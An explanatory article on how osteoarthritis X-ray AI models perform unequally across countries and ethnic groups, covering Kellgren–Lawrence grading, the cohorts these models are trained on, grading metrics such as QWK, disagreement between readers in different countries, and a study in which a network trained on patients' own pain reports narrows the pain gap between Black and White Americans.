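# Bias across geographic and ethnic populations in osteoarthritis imaging AI

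## Osteoarthritis X-rays, the cohorts models learn from, and how unequal performance is measured

Osteoarthritis imaging AI is software that analyzes X-rays or other scans of a joint to estimate how far osteoarthritis has advanced, how fast it will worsen or how much pain it causes. Bias across populations means the software works better for patients from some countries or ethnic groups than for others. Most models were trained on data from volunteers in a few American cities, mainly participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a public research cohort whose members were nearly all White or Black. A hospital in China or Bangladesh has different patients, X-ray equipment and doctors grading the images, and any of these differences could make such a model less reliable there.

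### What the X-ray shows

Osteoarthritis is the slow breakdown of a joint. Cartilage, the smooth tissue that caps the ends of the bones, wears away, and the bone beneath it and the muscles around it also change. Patients notice pain, stiffness, swelling and loss of movement. Alam, Mahi and colleagues (2026) report in *KneeFS-Net* that 595 million people worldwide had the disease in 2020 and that the knee is the most common site.

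Cartilage barely shows on an X-ray, so it appears as a dark gap between the thigh bone and the shin bone. The gap narrows as the cartilage thins, which radiologists call joint space narrowing. They also look for osteophytes, bony spurs at the edges of the joint, and for sclerosis, where the bone under the worn cartilage has become denser and looks whiter. An X-ray is cheap and quick, but it detects early disease and soft-tissue damage poorly, as Rani, Rout and colleagues (2026) point out in *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis*.

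The Kellgren–Lawrence (KL) grade is the usual way to turn these signs into a number. The scale grew out of work on British patients in the 1950s, and the World Health Organization recognised it as the standard in 1961. Rani and colleagues give the five grades as follows.

| KL grade | Name | Signs on the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | No narrowing and no bony reaction |
| 1 | Doubtful | Doubtful narrowing, possible small osteophytes |
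| 2 | Mild | Definite osteophytes, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate | Moderate osteophytes, definite narrowing, some sclerosis, possible deformity of the bone ends |
| 4 | Severe | Large osteophytes, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis, definite deformity |

Researchers usually count a knee as having osteoarthritis from grade 2 upward. The grade definitions rely heavily on words like "doubtful" and "possible", and readers often disagree about neighbouring grades, especially when the disease is mild.

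### How a network learns to grade

Most grading models are convolutional neural networks, which slide small numerical filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of texture, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The final layer gives a probability for each of the five KL grades.

At the start of training, the network's outputs are close to useless. The developer feeds in a knee image, compares the output with a human reader's grade, and calculates a penalty for the mismatch. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each filter weight contributed to the penalty, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. After many passes through thousands of images, the network reproduces the human grades fairly well. Many developers save effort by starting with a network already trained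 to classify other images and training it further on knee images.

The human grade is the only standard of correctness in this process, so a network trained on strict readers' grades learns to grade strictly too.

Developers need to test the network on knees that were not used in training. The public cohorts include both knees of most participants, often X-rayed again at later visits, and two images of one person look alike. Rani and colleagues warn that randomly splitting the images can put the same person in both the training and test sets, which makes the results too good. Alam and colleagues avoided this with KneeFS-Net, a small network that they developed in Bangladesh using OAI data. They took a public release of 8,260 OAI knee images from 4,130 people and split it by participant, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10%, or 826 knees, for the final test. Even a split by participant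 only measures performance on knees from the same clinics, X-ray protocol and readers as the training knees. Testing a model on patients from an institution or cohort that supplied none of its training data is called external validation.

### The two American cohorts

The OAI recruited 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 between 2004 and 2006 in Baltimore, Columbus, Pittsburgh and Pawtucket, Rhode Island. Some already had painful knee osteoarthritis that showed on X-ray. A larger group of 3,285 did not, but had risk factors such as excess weight, an old knee injury or a family history of knee replacement (Oliinyk, Mastbergen and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing Five Major Knee Osteoarthritis Cohort Studies*). Recruiters found participants through mailings, newspaper advertisements, a website and talks at churches and community meetings (*Cohort profile*, a paper on hip cohorts). People of every ethnic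 group could join. The study excluded anyone with rheumatoid arthritis, severe joint space narrowing or two artificial knees, and anyone who could not have an MRI scan (*The impact of waist circumference on function and physical activity*).

The X-rays followed a strict protocol in which participants stood with their weight on both legs, their knees bent 20 to 30 degrees and their feet turned inward 10 degrees. A plastic positioning frame kept the stance the same from visit to visit. Central readers then assigned the KL grades, so the four clinics did not each apply their own grading habits.

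The second cohort, the Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study (MOST), is similar in most respects. It enrolled 3,026 people aged 50 to 79 between 2003 and 2005, about half in Iowa and half in Alabama, mainly by mass mailing. The MOST recruitment plan (2023) set targets by age, gender and minority status. Roughly a third of the participants had knee osteoarthritis, and the rest were at high risk. They too stood with bent knees for the X-ray. Under the MOST reading protocol, two expert readers at Boston University graded each set of films without knowing the participants' clinical details, and an adjudication procedure settled their disagreements on key features. Boston University also supplied the grades for widely used versions of the OAI images.

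Both datasets are large, carefully graded and open to researchers, which makes them an obvious choice for developers. Studies that predict how knee osteoarthritis will progress rely heavily on the OAI. Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues (2026), in *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, searched the literature up to June 2026 and found 33 studies of deep learning models for this task, 32 of which trained on the OAI. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Value of Machine Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Progression*, included simpler statistical models as well in a slightly earlier count and found OAI data in 29 of 32 studies.

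Those two reviews cover models that forecast the disease, and no equally systematic count exists for models that grade it. Rani and colleagues list 24 uses of X-ray data in grading research, of which 14 draw on the OAI and two more on MOST alone. They deliberately favoured studies with public data, so their list probably overstates how much grading research relies on these two cohorts.

External validation is much rarer. Only nine of the 33 studies in Gillani and colleagues' review tested a model on independent data, and eight of those nine used MOST. Another five held back one of the OAI's own clinics for testing, which Gillani and colleagues do not accept as independent because the clinic shares the others' protocol and quality control. The median AUC was 0.81 on internal tests and 0.75 on external ones. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random knee that got worse above a random knee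 that did not; 0.5 is guessing.) These medians come from 40 internal and 10 external results that are not paired by model, so the difference of 0.06 is only a rough guide to how far a given model's AUC falls on external data. MOST is also a mild test because, like the OAI, it has American participants of similar age, the same bent-knee stance and grades from Boston University, so a model that does well on it could still fail in Dhaka.

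### How narrow the data are

Nearly all OAI participants were Black or White. Among the 4,172 participants with complete records of pain, X-rays, race and income, about 17% were Black, and about 97% of the others were White. All other groups together made up about 2.5% of the sample, or roughly 100 people.

Some racial and ethnic groups are just as poorly represented among participants who have the disease. *Racial differences in symptom management approaches among persons with radiographic knee osteoarthritis* analysed OAI participants with osteoarthritis on X-ray in at least one knee. Of these, 2,075 identified as Caucasian, 508 as African American, 38 as Hispanic and 58 as any "other race". The study excluded the last two groups because they were too small to analyse. MOST is no more diverse. In the baseline table of *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning*, the non-Caucasian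 share is 16.6% in MOST and 19.2% in the OAI.

The shortage of OAI participants who are neither Black nor White limits testing as much as training. If a developer holds back a tenth of the participants, about 413 people, only about ten will be from this group. That is too few to estimate a model's accuracy for Asian Americans, so even a careful developer would miss a problem there.

More varied American data exist. Price, Adleberg and colleagues (2024), in *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset*, gathered more than half a million knee X-rays from 83,011 patients at four affiliated hospitals. Of the patients, 40.4% were Black and 3.5% (2,893) were Asian. But an existing AI model assigned the KL grades, and the team did not check them systematically. Radiologists would have to read a good share of the images before the dataset could provide reference grades, the human grades against which researchers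 score a model.

### Three kinds of domain shift

Researchers use the term "domain shift" for any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. The term covers three quite different situations.

People at a new hospital may be younger, heavier or less ill than the training cohort. The OAI sought out people at risk of knee osteoarthritis, and *Next-Level Prediction of Structural Progression in Knee Osteoarthritis* reports that risk factors for the disease are more common in it than in community cohorts. A network trained on such a group learns how often each grade occurs there as well as what each grade looks like, so it may favor the wrong grade for ambiguous images from a general clinic.

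The same knee can look different on two X-rays. If a clinic has no positioning frame and takes X-rays with the leg straight, the thigh bone and shin bone meet at a different part of their surfaces than when the knee is bent, and the gap between them often looks wider. A model that learned to recognize narrowing from bent-knee X-rays could therefore give too low a grade. Differences in noise, contrast and image scale can also cause errors.

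The same X-ray can be classified differently even within one cohort, because MOST changed its rule for knees that develop a definite osteophyte while the joint space stays normal. MOST readers gave these knees a special code, "2N". In the readings for visits up to month 84, a 2N knee counts as free of osteoarthritis, but in the readings for months 144 and 168 it counts as having osteoarthritis. A model that agreed perfectly with the first rule would misclassify every 2N knee under the second, even if the images were identical.

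The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Ungraded local X-rays can help a developer deal with unfamiliar image quality, but they won't help if local radiologists draw the line between grades 1 and 2 differently. Alam and colleagues point out that neither of two adaptation methods that need no labels can correct a change in how image features map to grades. To correct that, a developer needs local grades and has to decide whose grading is right.

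### Gaps between countries and gaps between ethnic groups

A performance gap is a difference in a model's accuracy or error between two groups of patients. Studies in this field measure two different kinds of gap, which are easy to confuse.

When researchers test an American-trained model at a hospital in another country, the patients, the images and the radiologists who grade them all change. A drop in performance shows that the model is less reliable at that hospital, but not that the patients' ethnicity is the cause. The model might do equally badly on a White patient X-rayed on the same machine and graded by the same radiologist.

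Comparing Black and White participants within the OAI removes much of this confusion. Everyone stood in the same kind of frame for their X-rays, and one central system supplied the grades, so a performance gap is harder to blame on equipment or local reading habits. The groups can still differ in disease severity, weight or income, and central readers could in principle consistently misjudge one group's knees. The comparison also requires enough participants from each group, so the OAI can be used to study Black and White Americans but almost no one else. Most of the tests abroad measure how a model performs at a particular hospital, without isolating the effect of ethnicity.

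### Accuracy, error and kappa

Accuracy, one of three measures that recur in this literature, is the share of knees for which the model gives exactly the reference grade. All errors lower it equally, whether the model mistakes grade 1 for grade 2 or calls a knee with severe osteoarthritis normal.

Mean absolute error corrects this by averaging how many grades off each prediction is. The AI model that graded the Emory images had earlier reached 75.9% accuracy on MOST, and 93.5% of its errors were off by one grade, according to Price and colleagues. If the remaining errors were off by two grades, its mean absolute error was about 0.26. A model with the same accuracy would have a mean absolute error of 0.48 if all its errors were off by two grades.

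Both measures depend on which grades are common in the test group. KneeFS-Net correctly classified every grade 4 knee in its OAI test set but only 59.9% of grade 1 knees. Its overall accuracy would drop in a clinic where most knees are grade 1, even if its accuracy on each grade stayed the same.

The third measure, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), is the headline result in much of the grading research. It compares a model's disagreement with the reference grades to the disagreement that chance alone would produce, and it weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

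QWK = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j) ] / [ Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j) ]

Here O(i, j) is the share of knees with reference grade i and model grade j. E(i, j) is the share we would expect if the two sets of grades had nothing to do with each other, which is the share of knees with reference grade i multiplied by the share with model grade j. Both sums run over all pairs of grades. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. (Some versions divide each weight by 16, the largest possible squared error, but this cancels out.)

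The formula hides a dependence on the patients that is easy to bring out. The top of the fraction is just the model's mean squared error. The bottom is the average squared difference between a model grade and a reference grade drawn independently of each other, and basic statistics gives this as

variance of model grades + variance of reference grades + (difference between their means)².

Now suppose that the model's grades have the same mean and the same variance as the reference grades. The last term vanishes, the other two are equal, and

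QWK = 1 − (mean squared error) / (2 × variance of grades).

This is exact under those conditions and a good approximation when they nearly hold. So QWK falls when the model makes bigger errors or when the patients' grades are less spread out.

Two hypothetical clinics have ten knees each. Clinic A has two knees of every grade from 0 to 4, so the variance in grade is 2. Clinic B has five knees of grade 1 and five of grade 2, so the variance is 0.25. The model makes the same two mistakes at each clinic, calling one grade 1 knee a 2 and one grade 2 knee a 1.

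| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean squared error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Variance of grades | 2 | 0.25 |
| QWK | 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95 | 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.60 |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the model had collapsed at clinic B.

Real cohorts differ less than this, but enough to matter. The grade counts that Alam and colleagues publish give a variance of about 1.41 in their OAI images, 0.99 in X-rays from a single Bangladeshi hospital and 0.86 in X-rays from a Bangladeshi teleradiology network, which sends images from many centres to radiologists elsewhere. On the OAI test set, KneeFS-Net had a mean squared error of about 0.38 (again taking its few larger errors as two grades each). The approximation then gives a QWK of 0.86, and Alam and colleagues report 0.863. With the same squared error, the approximation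 gives about 0.81 at the hospital and 0.78 in the network. A model's QWK could therefore be 0.05 to 0.08 lower in these Bangladeshi cohorts than in the US cohort, even if it graded no worse. Conversely, a hospital that sees many normal and many severe knees will have a wide spread of grades, so a model can make larger errors there and still have a respectable QWK.

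## Whether one X-ray grade means the same thing in different populations

If radiologists in Seoul grade more strictly than radiologists in Boston, the difference counts as model error in accuracy, mean absolute error and QWK. A poor result abroad is therefore hard to interpret unless each grade means the same severity in both places.

*Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared KL grades from China, Japan, South Korea and the United States to see whether knees with higher grades hurt more in every population.

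### Five cohorts and their readers

The 3,021 participants came from five cohorts. The OAI supplied 1,735 White and 394 Black Americans. The others were 252 residents of Beijing, 221 residents of Wuchuan (a farming county in Inner Mongolia), 297 Japanese from the ROAD study and 122 Koreans from the Hallym Aging Study. All stood for their X-rays, but each team used its own knee-positioning method and readers.

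| Cohort | Knee position | Who graded the films | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Straight | One radiologist | 0.79 (same reader twice) |
| Wuchuan | Straight | One investigator trained at Boston University | 0.92 (same reader twice) |
| ROAD, Japan | Set with a foot map and live X-ray guidance | One orthopaedist | 0.86 (same reader twice), 0.80 (between readers) |
| Hallym, Korea | Slightly bent, in a plastic frame | One rheumatologist, with a second for films that got two different grades | 0.89 (same reader twice, osteoarthritis or not) |
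| OAI | Bent, in a plastic frame | Two readers in Boston, with a third for disagreements | None given |

The Chinese cohorts had some link to American practice. The Beijing radiologist followed the reading protocol of the Framingham Osteoarthritis Study, an older study of a White population in Massachusetts, and the Wuchuan reader had trained in Boston. Wang and colleagues mention no such link for Japan or Korea, and no test in which readers from different countries graded the same films. Each kappa in the table measures agreement within one team. A reader can be consistent but stricter than readers elsewhere, so a kappa of 0.92 is not evidence that grade 2 means the same thing in Wuchuan as in Boston.

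Even the knee position used in the Wuchuan X-rays is uncertain. Two papers with two authors in common describe it differently. Lin, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Risk Factors for Radiographic Tibiofemoral Knee Osteoarthritis*, say the knees were partly bent, whereas Wang and colleagues say they were fully straight.

### Pain at the same grade

People differ in how readily they report pain, and cultures may too. Wang and colleagues therefore compared each person's two knees. For the main analysis, they selected people with frequent pain in only one knee and checked whether that knee had the higher grade. A person's pain tolerance, income and mood are the same for both knees, so none of these can explain a difference between them.

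The table gives odds ratios relative to grade 0, with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 3.7 means the odds of pain were 3.7 times as high as in a grade 0 knee.

| Population | Pairs of knees | Grade 2 | Grades 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Chinese | 252 | 6.8 (2.6–17.8) | 16.8 (5.3–53.2) |
| Rural Chinese | 221 | 3.8 (1.1–12.9) | 9.4 (1.7–52.5) |
| Japanese | 297 | 3.0 (0.8–11.6) | 24.2 (4.8–121.8) |
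| Korean | 98 | 6.6 (1.7–26.2) | 10.0 (2.0–49.9) |
| Black American | 212 | 3.5 (1.7–7.3) | 8.5 (3.6–20.3) |
| White American | 835 | 3.7 (2.6–5.1) | 15.8 (10.1–24.8) |

Higher grades went with more pain in every sample, so the scale tracks something that matters to patients. But the intervals are very wide. The Japanese result for grade 2 is compatible with no effect, and a twofold difference between two of the Asian samples could easily go undetected.

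Half the knees in each sample were painful by design, so the raw counts can't show how common pain is at a given grade in the wider population. Within the matched pairs, the share of grade 2 knees that were painful ranged from 47% in Japan to 61% in rural China. For grades 3 and 4, it ranged from 62% in Korea to 72% among White Americans. Across all the samples, 44% of grade 0 knees were painful and 32% of grade 3 and 4 knees were not.

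Comparing knees within each person also hides differences between readers. If one reader graded most knees a step higher than a colleague would, each person's worse knee would usually still get the higher grade, and higher grades would still be linked with pain. The results could look much the same even if the five teams used different cutoffs between grades.

The results for painless knees suggest that the Korean and Japanese readers may not have graded alike. The Korean and Japanese participants were close in average age (70 and 71) and body mass index (25 and 24), but 62% of the painless Japanese knees had grade 2 or higher, against 26% of the painless Korean ones. More of the Japanese participants were women, who get more knee osteoarthritis, and the two teams positioned the knee differently. The Japanese participants may also have had more disease. Some of the gap could equally come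 from a Japanese reader who called an osteophyte "definite" more readily, and the study can't separate these explanations.

Way of life probably matters too, at least for pain. Wang and colleagues point out that osteoarthritis on X-ray is about as common in Wuchuan as in Beijing, but osteoarthritis with symptoms is twice as common in Wuchuan. Participants in the two cohorts were asked almost the same question about pain. Lin and colleagues found that 91% of the Wuchuan participants had spent their working lives in heavy physical labour and 85% were still working. Farm work may make a worn knee hurt more, or farmers may notice the pain more because they can't rest.

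### A British scale with several wordings

Jonas Kellgren studied rheumatism in English coal miners and found that doctors disagreed widely about X-rays of the hand. He and John Lawrence published their scale in 1957 to give everyone the same reference images. Two observers used it to grade films of eight joints from 85 people aged 55 to 64. Agreement was highest for the knee, with a correlation of 0.83 between the observers. The paper named the five grades and listed the signs of osteoarthritis, but only the later atlas matched signs to grades.

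Researchers have since reworded the grades, often without mentioning it. One version of grade 2 requires an unimpaired joint space instead of "possible narrowing", so a knee with an osteophyte and slight narrowing no longer fits the description.

In *Impact of different descriptions of the Kellgren and Lawrence classification criteria*, Schiphof, de Klerk and colleagues (2011) measured how much the wording of the criteria affects grading. They had already found five versions in use, including the original. Two readers graded X-rays of 3,071 people in the Rotterdam Study using the original wording, and used each alternative on a random fifth of the films. All four alternatives put more people at grade 1 or above than the original did, and agreed poorly with it at that cut-off. The wording made little difference at the cut-offs for grades 2 and 3. Differences in wording should therefore be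 a fairly small problem for a model that only has to detect osteoarthritis (grade 2 or above), but a model that has to separate grade 0 from grade 1 is vulnerable to them.

Rules for settling disagreements between readers can matter as much as wording. Hong, Noh and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence of and demographic factors associated with radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, analysed a Korean national survey of 12,287 adults aged 50 and over. Two radiologists graded each X-ray, and when they differed by one grade, the survey used the higher one. A knee graded 1 by one radiologist and 2 by the other therefore counted as osteoarthritis. In the OAI, the readers would have discussed that knee with a third reader, and the final grade could have been 1 or 2. The Korean radiologists agreed on 85% to 95% of grades, depending on the year, so the rule affected a minority of knees, but it nearly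 always raised their grades. The survey's estimate of knee osteoarthritis prevalence, 35.1%, is partly a result of this rule.

### How often readers disagree

Estimates of reader agreement on the KL scale vary widely. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) cites values from 0.56 to 0.80 between readers, and from 0.26 to 0.88 for one reader grading the same films twice. At the team's own hospital in Guangzhou, eight readers graded 3,162 knee X-rays, with two of them grading each image independently. The two grades matched on 2,295 images, or 73%. The team dropped the rest, which left only grades that both readers agreed on but also removed the knees that doctors find hardest to grade.

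Even experienced surgeons can disagree on X-ray grades. *Reproducibility assessment of different descriptions of the Kellgren and Lawrence classification* (2016) tested three knee surgeons at one hospital in Rio de Janeiro on X-rays of 72 patients. Agreement between them was low with the original wording of the classification and with every variant. One surgeon gave almost identical grades a month later (kappas of 0.97 to 1), while another's two sets of grades barely agreed (0.34 to 0.35). With this much disagreement within one hospital, a difference in grades between two countries could come from which surgeons did the grading.

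Direct comparisons between countries are more useful here. *Development of a convolutional neural network for diagnosing osteoarthritis* reports that a radiologist for the Brazilian cohort ELSA-Brasil and one who had read films for the US studies Framingham and MOST agreed with a kappa of 0.755 on whether a knee had osteoarthritis. The Brazilian radiologist's agreement with their own earlier readings was 0.891. This shows that readers in two countries can agree fairly well on whether osteoarthritis is present, but the 0.755 figure doesn't measure agreement on the five separate grades.

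Most disputes are over the mild grades, and Alkhatatbeh and colleagues single out 0 and 1 as especially ambiguous. In *Automating classification of osteoarthritis according to Kellgren-Lawrence in the knee*, Olsson, Akbarian and colleagues (2021) trained a network on X-rays from one Stockholm hospital and found that it had most trouble distinguishing grades 1 and 2. Its AUC was 0.97 for recognising grade 0 and only 0.80 for grade 2. The training and test images came from the same, mainly White, patient population, so ethnic differences aren't needed to explain this confusion. Two medical students graded the training images, while two senior orthopaedic surgeons graded the test images. If the students and surgeons differed on what counts as a definite osteophyte, some of the network's errors came from the students' grading.

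### Real differences in the disease

Differences between X-ray readers can't explain everything, because osteoarthritis itself takes different forms in different populations. The Beijing study copied Framingham's methods so that the two could be compared. The Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Prevalence of Osteoarthritis of the Knee is High in Chinese Population* reports that knee osteoarthritis on X-ray was 1.45 times as prevalent in Beijing women as in Framingham women of the same age, even though Chinese people are thinner on average. The men's rates were about equal. Disease in both knees was more common in Beijing, and severe disease was more common in the United States. Physical activity and genes are possible reasons, though activity is a less convincing one because Beijing men were very active too.

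The affected side of the joint also differs. Lin and colleagues report that osteoarthritis of the outer (lateral) half of the knee was two to three times as common in Beijing and Wuchuan as in Framingham. The inner half was still the more common site in Wuchuan, where 13.7% of women had disease on the inner side and 6.7% had it on the outer side.

Leg shape may be the reason. In a knock-kneed leg the shin angles outward, which shifts weight onto the outer half of the knee. Among knees without osteoarthritis, the average outward angle was 4.9 degrees in Wuchuan, 4.3 in Beijing and 2.6 in Framingham. The Wuchuan team used a hand-held goniometer accurate to one degree, so the 0.6-degree difference from Beijing means little, but the gap between the Chinese cohorts and Framingham is larger. Small samples of Japanese adults and Chinese women have been more bow-legged than White comparison groups,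 so the larger outward angle isn't a general East Asian trait. *Static Knee Alignment Measurements among Caucasians and African Americans* (2009) found no significant difference in alignment between Black and White Americans among 175 people without osteoarthritis.

Broad ethnic labels are a poor guide to these patterns. Costantini, Darbinian and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic variation in the prevalence of knee osteoarthritis*, note that US surveys suggest less osteoarthritis among Asian Americans than among White or Black Americans, which is nearly the opposite of the Beijing result for women. Most of the data don't distinguish between Asian groups.

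For a grading model, outer-side disease is the most worrying difference. The KL scale gives the same grade to narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee, but the two look different on an X-ray. A network trained on few outer-side cases may undergrade them, and this would be the model's error, which changing the readers could not fix.

### One model, two groups of readers

Reader disagreement can be mistaken for model error. Suppose a clinic X-rays 100 knees, and ten have a small bump at the edge of the bone that might or might not be an osteophyte. Readers in group A require an unmistakable spur for grade 2, so they call all ten grade 1. Readers in group B call them grade 2. The two groups agree on the other 90.

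| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Group B | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

Now suppose that a network has learned from group A and reproduces its grades exactly. Against group A's grades, its accuracy is 100%. Against group B's, accuracy is 90% and the mean absolute error is 0.10. The variances of the two sets of grades are 1.75 and 1.74 and their means differ by 0.1, so

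QWK = 1 − 0.10 / (1.75 + 1.74 + 0.01) = 0.97.

The QWK looks excellent, but the network detects only 45 of the 55 knees that group B counts as having osteoarthritis. Anyone using the network to detect the disease would conclude that it misses 18% of cases.

A human reader from group A would get the same scores as the network, including the ten "missed" cases, so all of the network's measured error comes from disagreement between the two groups of readers. A second network trained on group B's grades would score 100% without being any better at detecting osteophytes.

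The apparent loss of accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If group A had put 50 knees at grade 1 instead of 25, and two-fifths of them were still borderline, 20 knees would change grade and accuracy would drop to 80%.

All the errors in this example fall on one border between grades and go in one direction. This suggests that the two groups of readers grade differently, but it doesn't prove it, because straight-leg X-rays could also make a model grade too low. To find the cause, group A's readers would have to grade the new clinic's films without seeing group B's grades. If the network's grades match theirs, the errors come from the difference between readers. If not, they come from the patients or the images.

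## Predicting the knee pain of Black and White Americans from X-rays

In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) investigated why Black participants in the OAI reported more knee pain than White participants with the same KL grade. X-ray readers could agree on every KL grade and all miss a cause of knee pain. If that cause were more common in one racial group, a network trained on their grades would miss it too, and testing the network against those grades would not reveal the problem. Pierson and colleagues therefore trained their network on participants' own reports of pain.

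### A gap that KL grades barely explain

The pain reports come from the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS), a 42-item questionnaire. Orthopedics This Week's *Getting to the Heart of Racial Disparities in OA* (2021) lists its five parts: pain, other symptoms, daily activities, sport and recreation, and quality of life. Pierson and colleagues used the pain part, which asks how often the knee hurts and how severe the pain is during activities such as straightening it fully. Each knee gets its own score from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more pain.

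Black participants' knee pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of the other participants, nearly all of whom were White. This gap is about two-thirds of the standard deviation across all knees (16.2 points). The median Black participant was in more pain than three-quarters of the non-Black participants.

Black participants also had more osteoarthritis on X-ray. KL grade was 2 or higher in 56% of their knees, compared with 46% of all knees. The gap in pain was still 9.7 points after adjustment for KL grade.

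Researchers had usually attributed the remainder to causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation. The cause matters for treatment because psychological support can help with stress, while physiotherapy and surgery act on the knee. But this explanation holds only if the KL grade captures all the painful damage, and a scale based on British patients may not.

### Training on patients' reports

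Pierson and colleagues used X-rays from five visits over four years. Each X-ray shows both knees, and each knee at each visit counted as one example. The training and tuning data contained 25,049 examples from 2,877 people. The team fixed every detail of the method before analysing the test data, which contained 11,320 examples from 1,295 other people.

The network had 18 layers and had already learned to classify everyday photographs. During training, it received a penalty with two parts:

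penalty = (reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ (reader's score − predicted score)²

The sum covers the KL grade and 18 other features that OAI readers had scored, such as osteophytes and sclerosis, and λ sets how much weight these features get. This second part pushed the network towards medically meaningful patterns, so radiologists' knowledge entered the training. But the team chose its final settings by how well the network predicted pain, and averaged the predictions of the five best networks.

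Once trained, the network received only the X-ray, not the patient's race, income or body mass index. *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the impression that these were inputs too. If race had been an input, the network could have explained the racial gap simply by using it.

### From 10.6 points to 6.1

To measure how much of the gap a severity measure explains, Pierson and colleagues fitted this equation to the test data:

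reported pain = a + b × Black + c × severity

"Black" is 1 for Black participants and 0 for everyone else, so b is the pain gap that remains between Black participants and others with the same severity. The team fitted the equation once with the KL grade as the severity measure (converted to the KOOS scale) and once with the network's predicted pain. The gap was 9.7 points with the KL grade and 6.1 with the network's prediction.

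The share explained is the fraction of the original gap that disappears. For the network this is (10.6 − 6.1) / 10.6, or 42%, and for the KL grade it is (10.6 − 9.7) / 10.6, or 8%. The published figures, 43% and 9%, are higher because they come from unrounded numbers. The table gives the published figures with 95% confidence intervals, along with results for income and education.

| Groups compared | Gap in points | Gap after KL grade | Gap after predicted pain | Share explained by KL grade | Share explained by predicted pain |
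|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other participants | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% (3–16%) | 43% (33–56%) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% (5–29%) | 32% (18–50%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% (−1 to 18%) | 30% (18–44%) |

The network explained more than the KL grade did in every row, but the groups in those rows overlap. Among Black participants, 63% had lower incomes and 61% had no degree, while both figures were 34% among the other participants.

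In a regression like this one, the original gap always equals b plus c times the difference between the two groups' average severity. The 4.5 points that disappeared, or 43% of the gap, therefore equal c times the difference in average predicted pain. In closely related regressions, c was between 0.83 and 0.94, so the network must have predicted about five points more pain for Black participants' knees than for the others.

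If those five points reflect damage in the knee, that damage explains 43% of the gap. But a network that recognised Black patients from their X-rays and simply added five points would produce the same figure.

### Whether the network recognised race

This worry is realistic. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes work by Gichoya and colleagues in which networks recognised patients' racial identity very accurately from chest X-rays and other scans.

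Pierson and colleagues ran two checks that a network would fail if it only recognised race and income. First, they added race, income and education to a regression of reported pain on predicted pain, and the coefficient on predicted pain fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. Second, they found that the network predicted pain better than the KL grade did within each group, including Black participants.

A network that both measured real damage and recognised race could have passed this test. Suppose the damage was equally common in Black and White participants, and the network added five points for every patient it recognised as Black. Its predictions would still follow pain within each group, but the whole reduction in the racial gap would come from recognising race.

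### Retraining without Black participants

A retraining experiment gives better evidence on this point, although Pierson and colleagues designed it to test whether a diverse training set matters. They removed every Black participant from the training data and retrained the network. For comparison, they made five training sets of the same size by removing randomly chosen non-Black participants instead. They then tested all the resulting networks on the same people.

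The network trained without Black participants reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the KL grade did. The five networks trained on diverse data reduced it 4.9 times as much on average, and each reduced it significantly more than the network trained without Black participants (P < 0.001). They also predicted pain more accurately. The pattern was similar when the team removed everyone with a lower income, or everyone without a degree.

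Both kinds of network were trained on the same number of people from the same cohort, X-rayed under the same protocol, so the difference must come from who was in the training data.

Since the KL grade explains about 9% of the gap, these ratios mean that the network explains roughly 20% when trained without Black participants and 43% when trained with them. The 20% is hard to attribute to race recognition, because a network trained without Black patients could not have learned that they report more pain. It could still have used something correlated with both race and pain, such as body weight.

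The increase from 20% to 43% is more ambiguous. Pierson and colleagues argue that the network learned from Black participants about painful features that are rarer or less obvious in White participants. But including Black participants also let the network learn a link between race itself and pain, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. About 20% is therefore the safer estimate of what the X-rays explain without relying on race, and it is still twice what the KL grade explains.

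### Other shortcuts

A network can also pick up signs of the clinic or the X-ray machine. Pierson and colleagues tested which parts of the image mattered by covering one small region at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed. In their published example, the important regions were in and around the joint space of the correct knee.

They also adjusted for recruitment site, visit, age, sex, body mass index, past injury or surgery, smoking, drinking and marital status. The coefficient on predicted pain fell from 0.94 to 0.77, so most of the association remained. These characteristics together accounted for 32% of the variation in the network's predictions.

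In the last and stricter check on sites, Pierson and colleagues trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. (Other descriptions of the OAI count four clinics.) On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap at the site it had not trained on, well above the 7% for the KL grade but below the 43% in the main test. All the sites were part of the OAI, so this was not the external validation that Pierson and colleagues asked for.

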